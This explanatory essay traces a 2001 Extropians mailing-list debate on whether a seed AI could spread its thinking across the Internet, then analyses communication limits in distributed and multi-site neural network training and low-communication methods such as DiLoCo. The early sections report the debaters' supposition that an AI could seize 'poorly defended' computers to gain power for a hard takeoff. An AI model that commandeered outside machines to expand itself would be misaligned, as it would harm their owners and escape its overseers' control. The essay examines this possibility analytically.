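By 2001 SETI@home had enlisted millions of home computers, and some subscribers to the Extropians mailing list had their own team in it. They had also begun to ask whether an AI could use such machines. *Singularity and exi-GIMPS Team* (Brian Atkins, 1999) quotes an August 1999 message in which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that distributed computing would advance the Singularity, the point at which minds smarter than humans start to drive technological progress. But he said he knew of nobody on the list whose AI programs ran that way. That month, another subscriber argued that with a clever enough protocol the Internet would always surpass any central computer. Eugene Leitl replied in *IA vs. AI* (1999) that existing protocols were good enough and that the problem was bandwidth and latency.

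The main exchange ran from May 24 to June 2, 2001. It began when Yudkowsky (2001), in *Making Microsingularities*, remarked that many people found the idea of a slow Singularity silly. In the slow version, as Yudkowsky explained a few days later, people build an AI with human abilities, and it stays at about that level for decades. In the fast version, also called a hard takeoff, an AI that passes a certain threshold soon becomes superintelligent. Spike Jones, another subscriber, asked whether the world's computers would be too weak for the fast version if someone created a seed AI that year.

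Yudkowsky, by then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, answered that the Internet already held enough computing power for an AI to surpass humans. Much of this power was "poorly defended", so an AI could presumably take it. He thought a seed AI built in 2001 would have either enough hardware for a hard takeoff or too little to affect society at all, so it would not produce a slow Singularity.

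Robert Bradbury estimated roughly how many computers this would take. He assumed that a human brain performs at least 10¹⁶ operations per second, that a computer performs 10⁹, and that the world had 10¹⁰ computers. An AI would then need ten million computers, or one in a thousand, to match one brain. Ten billion computers would have been more than one for every person on Earth, but the ten million figure doesn't depend on that total. Bradbury's estimate for a brain was a few hundred times SETI@home's average speed over the following year.

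Bradbury also doubted that an AI could gain access to so many machines, because owners like him put theirs behind firewalls after a break-in. He argued that even if the AI matched one human brain, it would not improve quickly, because humans don't know how to redesign their own minds and an AI at that level would have no capacity left to make copies of itself and discard the unsuccessful ones.

### Why Rogers preferred a basement

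In *AI over the Internet*, James Rogers (2001) objected that undefended computing power is worthless to a program that can't use it. Slow links made distributed computing unsuitable for a very large share of algorithms and, in his view, for essentially every plausible AI design. Most problems would take longer to solve over the Internet than without it. Rogers expected more from an AI in a basement, whose owner could gradually add more computers nearby.

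Later that day Rogers explained that the performance of a distributed system peaks at some number of nodes and then falls. It peaks at fewer nodes when the network is slow or the problem is complex, so an AI on the Internet "would peak very early indeed". A seed AI would know enough to work this out, and would therefore be unlikely to spread.

Such peaks do occur, but their position depends on the algorithm and the size of the problem. When each node does more work between messages, the peak moves to a larger number of nodes, and a search for an encryption key can use millions.

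A different algorithm for the same problem can have a different peak. Elimination would have kept the matrix step of factoring in one place, but the block Wiedemann method later let clusters in three countries share it. By 1997 Bal and colleagues had made several programs run much faster across four clusters by changing how the programs communicated. The clusters were linked between Dutch universities by connections much better than a home connection, so the result didn't refute Rogers. But it showed that a program's first version is a poor guide to how well a problem can be divided among separate clusters.

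Rogers's example of a hard problem was protein folding, which he considered practically intractable even with all the computers on the Internet. The example mattered because Yudkowsky had suggested that an AI able to solve protein folding could order custom proteins and build advanced nanotechnology within days. Folding@home, which had started the year before, could estimate how fast a protein folds but could not produce one long simulation, so the Internet could help with some questions about folding but not others.

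On May 28 Rogers estimated that a task that took a basement cluster a day might take years over the Internet. He gave no calculation, but some programs would slow down that much. Suppose a program's nodes make a series of exchanges, each of which must wait for the last, and an exchange takes 100 milliseconds over the Internet.

| Exchanges per second in the basement | Waiting time over the Internet for one day's task |
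|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 hours |
| 100 | 10 days |
| 10,000 | 2.7 years |

A program that makes 10,000 exchanges per second has only 100 microseconds for each, little more than a short message took on the Space Simulator. It would spend most of its time communicating even on a cluster in the basement. Low bandwidth could cause a similar delay. A program that kept a 100 Mbit/s Fast Ethernet link full for a day would need almost five years to send the same data through a 56 kbit/s modem. Rogers's estimate is therefore right for programs that push a local network close to its limits, but far too pessimistic for one that exchanges a little data every second.

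### Small fast thoughts and large slow ones

Yudkowsky agreed that he wouldn't want to start developing an AI on the Internet. But he argued that if humans could write distributed code at all, a mature AI that had started on a Beowulf cluster and could rewrite its own program should find it fairly easy to adapt itself to the Internet. He compared this to eyesight. Beings who had evolved to write code might think it impossible to turn trillions of incoming photons into a model of moving objects, yet humans do it all the time.

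The comparison gives good reason to distrust human intuitions about what is difficult. But everyone knows that eyesight is possible, while nobody had seen a mind run on slow links. Rogers replied that he meant limits one could prove with pencil and paper, and asked how an AI would escape them without magic.

Yudkowsky answered that the AI would change how it thought. It could split off many independent packages of work and collect the results a second, a minute or an hour later. Its largest high-speed thought could not get any bigger, but it could have a huge number of small fast thoughts, or large ones that were very slow. He accepted that a human brain spread over the Internet would slow down. Sandberg's S is the number of clock cycles that pass while a signal crosses the system. It is near 1 for the brain, while parts of an Internet mind would be out of contact for millions or even trillions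 of cycles. (At 1 GHz, an hour is 3.6 trillion cycles.) But he argued that S alone isn't enough to work out how much less effective the thinking would be.

Such a package would have to require a lot of computation but little data. If a home computer works for an hour and spends ten seconds sending and receiving, it loses less than 0.3% of its time. A 56 kbit/s modem can carry 70 kilobytes in those ten seconds, which is plenty for a short question and its answer. If the computer also needs 100 megabytes of the AI's knowledge, the download takes four hours. It could keep that knowledge for later packages, but its copy would become outdated as the AI learned. Rogers made a similar point in his last post of the exchange, on June 2, when he wrote that an AI can't simply copy its data to outside nodes because keeping the data correct greatly reduces scalability.

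The weak point in Yudkowsky's case is the assumption that a suitable algorithm exists. A very intelligent programmer may find an algorithm that humans have missed, but not one that mathematics rules out. Yudkowsky partly allowed for this in another post, which described an AI as a system with many components, unlike the single algorithms that earlier researchers had called AI. A seed AI could rewrite a component that ran badly on the Internet, unless that kind of thought was itself unsuited to the Internet, in which case the component would stay in one place. This is a much safer claim, but it leaves open whether most of the mind could spread or almost none of it.

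If a tenth of the AI's work had to stay on its cluster, Amdahl's law implies that using the Internet could make it at most ten times as fast. But the AI could take on more of the work that could be split among many computers, just as Gustafson's scientists gave a larger machine a larger problem. Yudkowsky's huge number of small thoughts would be an example.

### Does every mind need interdependent data?

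Rogers did not accept the distinction between a system and an algorithm, because an organized set of algorithms is itself an algorithm. His whole case depended on a premise he gave on June 2, that any AI must have "a strong data inter-dependency", which makes a program hard to distribute. He expected the core of an AI to be small, less than 50,000 lines of code, with all its parts in close contact from the start.

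Even if an AI's data were strongly interdependent, slow links between its computers might not slow it down much. Bal and colleagues' simulation of water molecules had strongly interdependent data, yet it ran almost as fast on four clusters as on a single cluster of the same total size once it stopped sending the same data over the slow links repeatedly. Speed depends on how much new data must cross the slow links and whether any processor has to wait for it.

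Yudkowsky's description of a thought that wouldn't fit the Internet needs a similar correction. It involves many operations on a wide set of data, where no one can predict which operation will need to contact another immediately. The program that analyzed the board game Awari sent its updates to unpredictable places, yet with enough bandwidth it eventually ran well across three cities, because its processors could usually do other work while they waited. A program can therefore send unpredictable messages over long distances if it has enough bandwidth and doesn't need the answers urgently. Home connections in 2001 had far too little bandwidth for a program like the Awari one.

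Rogers presented the claim that intelligence requires interdependent data as his opinion, without proof. He supported it with the example of the brain, where simple units in a complex organization do everything. But the brain is only one example of a densely connected intelligent system, so it doesn't prove that every intelligent system must be densely connected.

He also pointed out that many businesses would have paid for faster versions of certain programs, yet nobody offered versions that ran on loosely connected computers. This is good evidence that those programs were difficult or impossible to convert, but weaker evidence about AI, because nobody had a general AI to convert.

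Rogers also argued from a slogan, "scalability, integrity, stability -- pick any two". He said there were theorems behind it but did not name them. The slogan resembles Brewer's conjecture of the year before, which became the CAP theorem, but that conjecture doesn't include scalability and applies only to programs that must always return up-to-date values. Rogers assumed that an AI needed both integrity and stability.

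Finally, Rogers argued that an AI could distribute only work that had almost no contact with its core, and that such work would have almost no effect on the core. But results that arrive infrequently can still matter. Each computer in the RSA-129 project sent about 20 relations a day, yet the factorization would have been impossible without those relations.

### Goertzel's list of what would spread

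Ben Goertzel had more direct experience of designing an AI for networked computers. His company, Webmind, had tried to build one before closing on April 2, 2001, as he relates in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001). *Webmind's Digital Environment*, an unpublished manuscript by Ben and Ted Goertzel, describes a program made up of linked nodes (here, small software objects). A link could lead to an object on another machine. Acting on that object took longer, but the infrastructure hid the difference from the software. This made the program easier to write but didn't reduce the delay.

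In the debate Goertzel took a position between Rogers and Yudkowsky. He was confident that some functions of a digital mind would suit the Internet very well and others would not:

- Conversation, perception and action in real time need a supercomputer or a powerful cluster. So do some kinds of logical thinking, which consist of fast steps in sequence.
- Computers with a constant, high-bandwidth connection could help the AI learn procedures. They would breed populations of candidate procedures and consult a central server to judge how good each one was.
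- Computers on modems could search the AI's log files for better settings.

The central server could become a bottleneck. If it answered 1,000 requests per second and each remote computer sent one per second, computers beyond the first thousand would only lengthen the queue. Searching old log files avoids this problem, because a computer can work for a long time on a file it already has. Goertzel's team had designed a framework for such work, Webworld, but had built only a crude prototype, and he reported no measurements.

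### The bootstrapping problem

Hal Finney thought nobody knew whether an architecture like the Internet could support human-level AI. He agreed with Rogers that only a small fraction of problems seemed to suit the Internet, and with Yudkowsky that someone might design a mind that did. He also pointed out that an AI might need the Internet's resources to become superhuman, but need superhuman skill to redesign itself to run there. Drawing on Yudkowsky's argument, he suggested that an "idiot savant" AI, superhuman only at designing software, could avoid this problem.

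Yudkowsky accepted that the problem could arise, in which case there would be no Singularity until someone could buy a large enough supercomputer. But he thought this unlikely because he expected software to be the main constraint. If progress was smooth, the AI's software would first become good enough for a takeoff using the whole Internet. A month or two later it would be good enough for one using the fastest supercomputer, and after another month or two for one using only the hardware on which it was developed.

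The order makes sense, since better software needs less hardware, but the months were guesses. If hardware were the constraint, the gap could be much longer. SETI@home delivered nearly four times the computing power of the fastest supercomputer of 2001. If supercomputers improved by 50% a year, they would take more than three years to reach that level. Yudkowsky had considered the possibility of a hardware constraint in his earlier essay *Singularity Analysis*. He named the AI's understanding of its own architecture as the major bottleneck, but added that the AI might still lack the raw computing power for human intelligence after optimizing itself.

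Finney's problem also has a simpler solution, which is for people to do the redesign. Human programmers were already writing software for scattered computers. After discussions on the Extropians list and a list run by Yudkowsky, Aaron Davidson and David Gobel founded Vastmind to rent out such computers. Davidson (2000) announced in *Vastmind* that people would sell or donate their spare computing power to large projects, and that the Singularity Institute could be a customer one day.

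Vastmind's founders suggested training thousands of neural networks for Sandberg, work that splits into independent tasks if each network fits on one computer. The company's first projects were to be an opening book for the board game Lines of Action and possibly a solution to Hex on a seven-by-seven board. Vastmind turned away volunteers with modems. Davidson explained that latency and unreliable connections were a bigger concern than bandwidth. The company planned to inspect the source code of every program before sending it to volunteers, which might have been difficult with an AI that kept rewriting itself.

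Yudkowsky thought Vastmind was worthwhile even if it brought the Singularity forward by only a few months, which could save ten million lives at the current death rate. But he didn't think the Singularity depended on it.

### Several minds instead of one

Robert Wasley questioned the assumption that there would be a single AI, and suggested that several independent systems, each with its own role, could divide a problem among themselves. John Marlow asked why no one could link several basement clusters, and pointed out that networks and computers would improve. Goertzel expected that AIs that exchanged the contents of their minds directly would be less separate than people, something between individuals and a society. If so, whether a system is one distributed mind or a group of minds depends partly on how much its parts exchange.

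Groups of people do intelligent work together over very slow links. Speech carries about 15 characters per second, while a 56 kbit/s modem could carry 7,000. But each person already has a complete mind, so the same approach works for AIs only if a complete AI fits on one node.

This makes the size of the smallest useful AI more important than the debaters recognized. By Bradbury's figures, a basement cluster of 16 computers would have had about 1/600,000 of a brain's computing power. If an AI needed as much computing power as a brain, Rogers's basement AI would have failed too. If it needed far less, one cluster might have run a complete AI, and other clusters on the Internet could have run more. There would then have been no bootstrapping problem, and slow links would have mattered much less.

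Leitl (2001), in *AIs on the Internut*, largely agreed with Rogers about the hardware of the day. He added that the Internet's layout was wrong for a mind, which would do better with a mesh of fast local connections and a few long-distance links than with a tree branching out from a backbone. He thought this might change within several decades, but admitted that he couldn't know.

### What evidence could have decided it?

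Rogers told Yudkowsky to treat the Internet as a single piece of hardware and calculate an AI's throughput on it. But that calculation requires an algorithm, and nobody had one for general intelligence. For a particular design, a programmer could have measured how long each part ran before needing data from another, how much data it needed, and whether it could do other work while waiting.

Goertzel's team could also have run an experiment. Bal and colleagues had slowed the links inside one cluster until they behaved like links between cities. The team could have done the same with Webmind and recorded which functions slowed down. A clearly intelligent design that ran faster as distant nodes were added would have refuted Rogers. Webmind had not reached general intelligence, so even success would have left room for doubt, and failure would have counted only against that design.

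Rogers would have needed a proof about how much communication an AI requires to establish that none could run well on the Internet. Such proofs exist for simpler tasks. If two computers each hold a million bits and must determine with certainty whether their data are identical, they have to exchange about a million bits in the worst case, whatever method they use.

The limit no longer applies if the two computers can accept a tiny risk of error. One computer treats its data as a single huge number, divides it by a random prime below 2⁶⁴, and sends the prime and the remainder, 128 bits in total. The other computer divides its own number by the same prime and compares the remainders. The chance of missing a difference is less than one in 100 billion.

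To prove that an AI could not have spread its thinking over the Internet of 2001, Rogers would therefore have had to name a task that every intelligent system must perform. The proof would also have had to show that this task needs frequent or large exchanges between computers even when occasional errors and outdated data are acceptable, but Rogers named no such task.

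## How much must computers exchange to train a neural network?

The calculation that Rogers proposed in 2001 was impossible without an algorithm. Today's most capable AI systems are made by training large neural networks, and engineers can calculate how much data nodes must exchange during that training. The result doesn't show how much every possible AI would need.

A large language model may have around a hundred layers. For each token, a layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by tables of parameters called matrices, and passes a new list to the next layer. The length of the list is called the layer's width. Engineers can divide training among the nodes by giving them different data, different slices of every layer, or different layers.

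### Data parallelism

In data parallelism, every node trains a replica of the model on its own share of the batch. The nodes exchange data only at the end of each step, when they add up their gradients in an operation called an all-reduce.

An efficient all-reduce divides the adding among the nodes. Each node collects one part of the gradient from all the others, adds up the versions and sends everyone the total. Each node therefore sends about two numbers per parameter per step, one before the adding and one after, whether there are ten nodes or ten thousand. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that this is the minimum if each message carries a running sum, although network switches that do the adding can halve the traffic.

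The messages are huge but infrequent. Latency holds up a step only about twice, so on slow links the limit is bandwidth.

The gradient is the same size however many tokens are in the batch, so larger batches would mean fewer exchanges. But a gradient is an estimate of the best direction for changing the parameters, and once the batch is large enough to make that estimate accurate, adding more data barely helps. McCandlish and colleagues conjectured in 2018 that the progress per step is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 + c/b), where b is the batch size and c is a critical batch size, which tends to rise during training. By this formula, a batch of the critical size gives half as much progress per step as an unlimited one, and a batch ten times the critical size gives 91% as much. Compared with training at the critical size, using the larger batch takes 45% fewer steps but five and a half times as much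 computing.

### The 5,000-year calculation

Epoch AI puts one exchange of DeepSeek-V3's gradients over 60 Mbit/s home connections at 8 days. At that speed, this is how long each node needs to send 43 trillion bits, which is two 32-bit numbers for each of the model's 671 billion parameters. Training used 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million, or about 235,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would take some 5,000 years. More volunteers wouldn't help, because each would still have to send the same amount.

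The same calculation gives a very different result in a data center. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives the bandwidth between GPUs at its Fairwater sites as 800 Gbit/s, and Epoch AI puts the total bandwidth of a 72-GPU rack's outside connections at 28.8 terabits per second (Tbit/s).

| Link | Bandwidth | One exchange | 235,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home upload | 60 Mbit/s | 8 days | about 5,000 years |
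| One data-center GPU | 800 Gbit/s | 54 seconds | 146 days |
| One rack of 72 GPUs | 28.8 Tbit/s | 1.5 seconds | 4 days |

Even 800 Gbit/s would be too slow for a three-month run. But DeepSeek-V3 doesn't fit in the memory of one GPU, so a replica has to occupy many. Each GPU exchanges gradients only for the parameters it holds, so all their links carry data at once.

Epoch AI also turned the question around. If volunteers with 60 Mbit/s connections were willing to spend ten minutes on each exchange, the largest model they could train would have about 600 million parameters, less than a thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's. (Methods that exchange gradients less often or compress them can raise this figure a great deal.)

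### Tensor parallelism

In tensor parallelism, each node holds a slice of every layer's matrices. Each node can calculate only part of a result, so the nodes must add their parts together after every one or two multiplications. With 100 layers and one exchange per layer in each of the forward and backward passes, a batch needs at least 200 exchanges, and each must finish before the next multiplication can start. The delays add up to 2 milliseconds if each exchange takes 10 microseconds, but to 7 seconds if each takes 35 milliseconds, a typical latency for home connections.

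In tensor parallelism, the nodes exchange results for every token, so a larger batch means more traffic. The method therefore needs low latency and high bandwidth, and engineers normally use it only inside a rack or a node with very fast wiring.

### Pipeline parallelism

In pipeline parallelism, each node holds a few consecutive layers. It runs a token through them and sends the resulting list of numbers to the node with the next layers. In the backward pass, that node sends back a list of the same length, containing the gradient for each number.

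If the whole batch went through at once, only one node would be working at any time. Engineers therefore cut the batch into microbatches, so that the first node can start on the second microbatch while the second node works on the first. With N nodes and m microbatches, the nodes are idle for (N − 1) ÷ (N − 1 + m) of the time. Eight nodes are idle 88% of the time with one microbatch, but only 18% with 32. Another schedule can remove the idle time by postponing the part of the backward pass that no other node is waiting for. It needs at least 2N − 1 microbatches and about twice the memory.

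Latency matters less in pipeline parallelism than in tensor parallelism because nodes exchange messages only where one node's layers end and the next node's begin, and a node can work on other microbatches while a message travels. Longer delays still require a schedule suited to them. *GeoPipe* (2025) reports that its schedule for pipelines spanning data centers cut idle time by 79% compared with a standard schedule.

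The amounts below compare the three methods on one simplified model with 100 layers, a width of 12,288 and about 120 billion parameters, trained on batches of 4 million tokens. They follow from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas, assuming 16 bits per number and, for tensor parallelism, eight nodes sharing each layer.

| Method | What a node sends | When | Amount per step | Time at 60 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
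| Data | gradients for all parameters | once per step | 0.5 terabytes | 18 hours |
| Tensor | partial results for every token | in every layer | 34 terabytes | 53 days |
| Pipeline | one list per token in each direction | between groups of layers | 0.2 terabytes | 7 hours |

Pipelines become more efficient as layers get wider, because computation grows with the square of the width while traffic grows only in proportion to it. Multiplying a list of 1,000 numbers by a square matrix takes a million multiplications, and the node then sends 1,000 numbers. At a width of 10,000, the node does 100 million multiplications and sends 10,000 numbers, so it does ten times as much work for each number it sends. Larger blocks of cells helped the weather forecast in much the same way.

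For this reason Epoch AI considers pipelines a practical choice for large models on slow connections. But wider layers reduce traffic per unit of computation only if each node holds as many layers as before, and a layer ten times as wide has 100 times as many parameters. If the nodes' memory doesn't grow, each can hold fewer layers, and traffic per unit of computation rises.

Large training runs combine all three methods. Dividing the work further by any one method increases its traffic, but the number of GPUs is the product of the three divisions, so engineers can use many GPUs without taking any one division very far. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, the language model Falcon-180B was trained on 4,096 GPUs, with 64 replicas, eight pipeline stages per replica and eight GPUs per stage. Engineers can use a fourth method for many newer models,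 whose layers contain many alternative sets of matrices, called experts. Each token uses only a few experts. Engineers can place the experts on different GPUs, but then tokens have to travel between GPUs in every layer.

### Why a single cluster also reaches a limit

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb is to use 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model ten times as large needs ten times as many tokens and 100 times as many FLOP. With the same batch size, it also needs ten times as many steps. To finish in the same time, engineers need 100 times as many GPUs, and each GPU does a tenth as much arithmetic per step.

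Smaller pieces of work are less efficient. If a GPU multiplies square matrices with half as many rows and columns, the arithmetic falls to an eighth but the data falls only to a quarter. As the matrices shrink further, the GPU eventually spends more time waiting for data than calculating.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that a three-month run on H100s, NVIDIA's leading GPU at the time, could reach about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP before each GPU fell below 80% of the speed it can sustain alone. The largest known run had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In its simplest form, the estimate assumes batches of 4 million tokens, 100 layers, nodes of eight GPUs that never fail, 20 tokens per parameter, and a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The result varies with the square of several of these numbers, so they consider the simple version accurate only to within a factor of 10 to 100.

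They also calculated a limit that more GPUs can't overcome. Each training step contains 400 matrix multiplications that must run in sequence, two per layer in each direction. At 9 microseconds each, including communication, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so at most about 2.2 billion steps fit in three months. With 4 million tokens per step and 20 tokens per parameter, the largest possible model has about 440 trillion parameters, and training it takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

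The largest possible training run shrinks with the square of the latency. If every multiplication had to wait 9 milliseconds for a message from another city, the limit would be a million times smaller, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about the size of GPT-4's training run.

Several of the assumptions are now out of date:

- **Batch size.** DeepSeek-V3's batches were 16 times as large as the estimate assumes. In the formula, this raises the limit about 250 times, but the limit also falls in proportion to a model's sparsity, the ratio of all its parameters to those it uses for each token. DeepSeek-V3's sparsity is about 18, which leaves a gain of about 14 times. Epoch AI calculated that if batches can grow as fast as one 2024 study found, efficiency starts to drop at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead.
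- **Hardware.** The group of GPUs with very fast wiring has grown from 8 to 72. But a GPU in these racks does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic per second as an H100, while its link to other racks is only about twice as fast. Faster chips have therefore not relieved the bottleneck between racks.
- **Failures.** Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report a failure every 18 minutes at that scale. Restarting the whole run takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves only 44% of the time for training. Their solution at Meta restarts only the replica with the failed GPU while the others continue, and raises the figure to 80%.

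No single site is yet powerful enough to test the original estimate. In mid-2026 Epoch AI estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta had the computing power of 769,000 H100s. At 30% of peak speed, that many H100s would perform about 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, less than a fifth of 2 × 10²⁸. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Wisconsin site to manage over 225 runs the size of GPT-4's per month by the end of 2027. At that rate, the site would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months.

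### A 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites

Companies may run out of electricity at one site before they reach the limits of their networks. They can then use multi-site training, in which one owner trains a single model across several data centers connected by dedicated links.

In 2025 Epoch AI sketched a training run spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States, near gas power plants with spare capacity. The sites would use 10 gigawatts in total, enough for about 3.7 million GPUs. In 100 days they would perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times as much as the largest run up to then. The model would have 72 trillion parameters and use 4 trillion of them for each token.

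The sites would use only data parallelism between them. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run would need 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. The sites would form a ring, and at every step each link would carry about as much data as one full gradient, or 1.15 petabits (quadrillion bits) at 16 bits per number. At 6 petabits per second, this would take 190 milliseconds, and the delay over 4,800 kilometers of fiber would add 24 more. Even if computing stopped during each exchange, the run would take less than 5% longer. At 0.2 petabits per second, the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic, each exchange would take almost 6 seconds, and the run would take more than twice as long.

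The sketch depends heavily on the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from smaller models. If batches were limited to DeepSeek-V3's 63 million tokens, each step would have to finish in 0.27 seconds, and a 0.21-second exchange would be a significant delay. The planned run is also larger than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's original limit. Epoch AI assumed that coordination within each site was a solved problem. Its calculation is therefore good evidence that distance need not slow such a run much, but little evidence about whether the GPUs within a site could all be kept busy.

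NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 GPUs, half near Chicago and half in Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers apart. Data took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip between the sites. The GPUs at each site first added up their gradients, so only the sums had to travel between the sites. The software sent these sums in chunks while the GPUs were still calculating. Training ran at over 96% of its speed at a single site.

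### What companies had built by late 2026

*Gemini* (2023) reports that Google trained the largest version of the model on groups of 4,096 chips in multiple data centers. Google split the model only within a group and used data parallelism between groups. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes data parallelism across groups of 8,960 chips, again in several data centers, though Epoch AI suspects that those data centers were a few neighboring buildings.

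Meta also works mainly with buildings that are close together. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster of hundreds of thousands of GPUs across several buildings in New Albany, Ohio, where Meta trained its Muse models. Meta plans to expand the cluster to about a million GPUs. According to Salpekar and colleagues, Meta keeps each replica within one building because latency is higher between buildings, and the exchange of gradients between replicas tolerates it better than the exchanges inside a replica do.

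Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives capacities of 16 to 48 petabits per second for connections between regions, which is three to eight times what Epoch AI's sketch requires. But the GPUs can typically send about 4.5 times as much data as their connection to this long-distance layer can carry, so most traffic has to stay local.

Microsoft has gone furthest in linking distant sites. Its Atlanta site began operating in October 2025 and its Wisconsin site by April 2026. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* puts them roughly 700 miles apart. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the company has laid or repurposed 120,000 miles of fiber for a dedicated network between its AI data centers, and that it spread them out because of the availability of land and power. Microsoft intends the sites to train models together,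 but its announcement doesn't name any model trained this way or say how much slower the training is.

A single site can still be enough to train a leading model. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at its site in Abilene, Texas, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Smaller companies can now link sites too. In July 2026, the networking company DriveNets (2026) announced a 111 Tbit/s connection between two GPU clusters 52 miles apart, with a latency of 0.9 milliseconds. Over this link, two sites could exchange 16-bit gradients for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in about a tenth of a second.

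Companies can also give distant sites different jobs. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training adjusts its parameters based on how well it did. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a system in which one data center trained the model and another generated the attempts. The second data center needed a fresh copy of the parameters at every step, and at first each of its GPUs waited 7.8 seconds for its copy during a 68-second step. The developers then sent a single copy between the data centers and distributed it locally, so only two GPUs had to wait for the slow link, and they waited 2.5 seconds. Bal and colleagues used the same method in 1997 to speed up their simulation of water molecules.

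## How can a neural network be trained over slow connections?

Over home connections, exchanging the full gradient at every step would take about 5,000 years for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. To save time, nodes can exchange data less often, send fewer or shorter numbers, and keep computing while messages travel. These shortcuts change the training, so only experiments can show how much they harm the finished model.

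### Training alone between exchanges

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training method, moves the parameters slightly against the gradient at each step. In ordinary data parallelism, every node applies the same combined gradient, so the replicas stay identical. In local SGD, each node trains its own replica for several steps, letting the replicas differ, and then all the nodes average their parameters and continue from the average. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, trace the idea to 1993 and note that researchers have reinvented it several times. In 2017 McMahan and colleagues proposed it, as "federated averaging", for training on phones without collecting their owners' data.

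Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted the method to language models. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, works in rounds:

1. Each of k nodes copies the shared parameters θ.
2. Node i takes H ordinary training steps on its own data and ends up with the parameters θᵢ. H is typically in the hundreds.
3. The node calculates its total change, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ, and the nodes average these changes: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ) ÷ k.
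4. An "outer optimizer" treats Δ as if it were a gradient and updates the shared parameters. DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum, which in a common form is v ← 0.9v + Δ, followed by θ ← θ − 0.7(Δ + 0.9v).

The nodes communicate only in step 3. If H is 1 and each node uses plain SGD, the method amounts to ordinary data parallelism. If the outer optimizer just uses the average, the method is federated averaging, which performed worse in the researchers' tests.

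The momentum v is a fading sum of past changes, so it amplifies changes that persist from round to round. If Δ stays the same, v grows to ten times Δ, and the shared model moves seven times as far per round as the average replica did. If Δ reverses direction every round, the shared model moves only about as far as the average replica.

The main experiment started with a 150-million-parameter model that had already been trained for 24,000 steps. Eight nodes then continued training it with DiLoCo for 128 rounds of 500 steps each. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

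| Method | Computing | Time | Exchanges | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One node | 1 | 1 | none | 16.23 |
| Eight nodes, exchanging gradients at every step | 8 | 1 | 64,000 | 15.30 |
| Eight nodes with DiLoCo | 8 | 1 | 128 | 15.02 |
| One node, eight times as many steps | 8 | 8 | none | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did better than ordinary data parallelism while using the same amount of computing and 1/500 as many exchanges. But a single node that took eight times as many steps did better still, because each step could build on all the earlier ones. DiLoCo finished sooner than that node but used its computing less efficiently.

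The method also tolerated infrequent and missed exchanges. With 1,000 steps between exchanges, perplexity was only 2.9% higher than with 50. When each node had a 50% chance of failing to send its changes in any round, perplexity rose by 2.1%.

Even so, DiLoCo alone is not enough for home connections. Charles and colleagues simulated using it to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. With an exchange at every step, the nodes would need 324 gigabits per second to spend half their time computing. With one exchange every 300 steps, they would need 1.7 gigabits per second, still 28 times a home upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

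### Why averaging works, and when it fails

Averaging two unrelated networks usually produces one that works poorly. Suppose a network contains one unit that responds to nouns and another that responds to verbs. A copy in which the two units have swapped places, along with their connections, produces exactly the same output. But the average of the two networks has two identical units that respond equally to nouns and verbs, so it can't distinguish nouns from verbs.

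DiLoCo's replicas avoid this problem because they start every round from the same parameters. After a few hundred small steps, a given unit should still have much the same function in every replica. Researchers have found that when two networks start training from the same parameters, the networks on a straight line between them in parameter space often work well too, a property called linear mode connectivity.

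Averaging the replicas can produce a better model than the individual replicas. Each replica's change includes both improvements that would help on any data and effects specific to the examples it happened to see, and averaging partly cancels those specific effects. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that the changes are almost at right angles to one another, so they have little in common. The average of eight such changes is only about 35% as long as each one.

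The average gets even shorter with more replicas, so an outer optimizer tuned for a few replicas takes steps that are too small when there are many. The researchers therefore averaged the lengths of the changes separately from their directions for most of the model. With 16 replicas of a model with 2 billion parameters, this raised the average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5 and on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6.

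The replicas must not drift too far apart, because averaging the parameters of replicas that have trained alone for too long can produce a worse model than any of them. In 1997 a grid solver could skip most of its exchanges between clusters because it usually reached the same answer anyway, but a neural network has no single right answer to reach. An image-recognition study in 2021 found that local SGD lost accuracy with 16 or more replicas. Douillard and colleagues saw no significant decline in language models with up to 64 replicas, but little benefit beyond eight.

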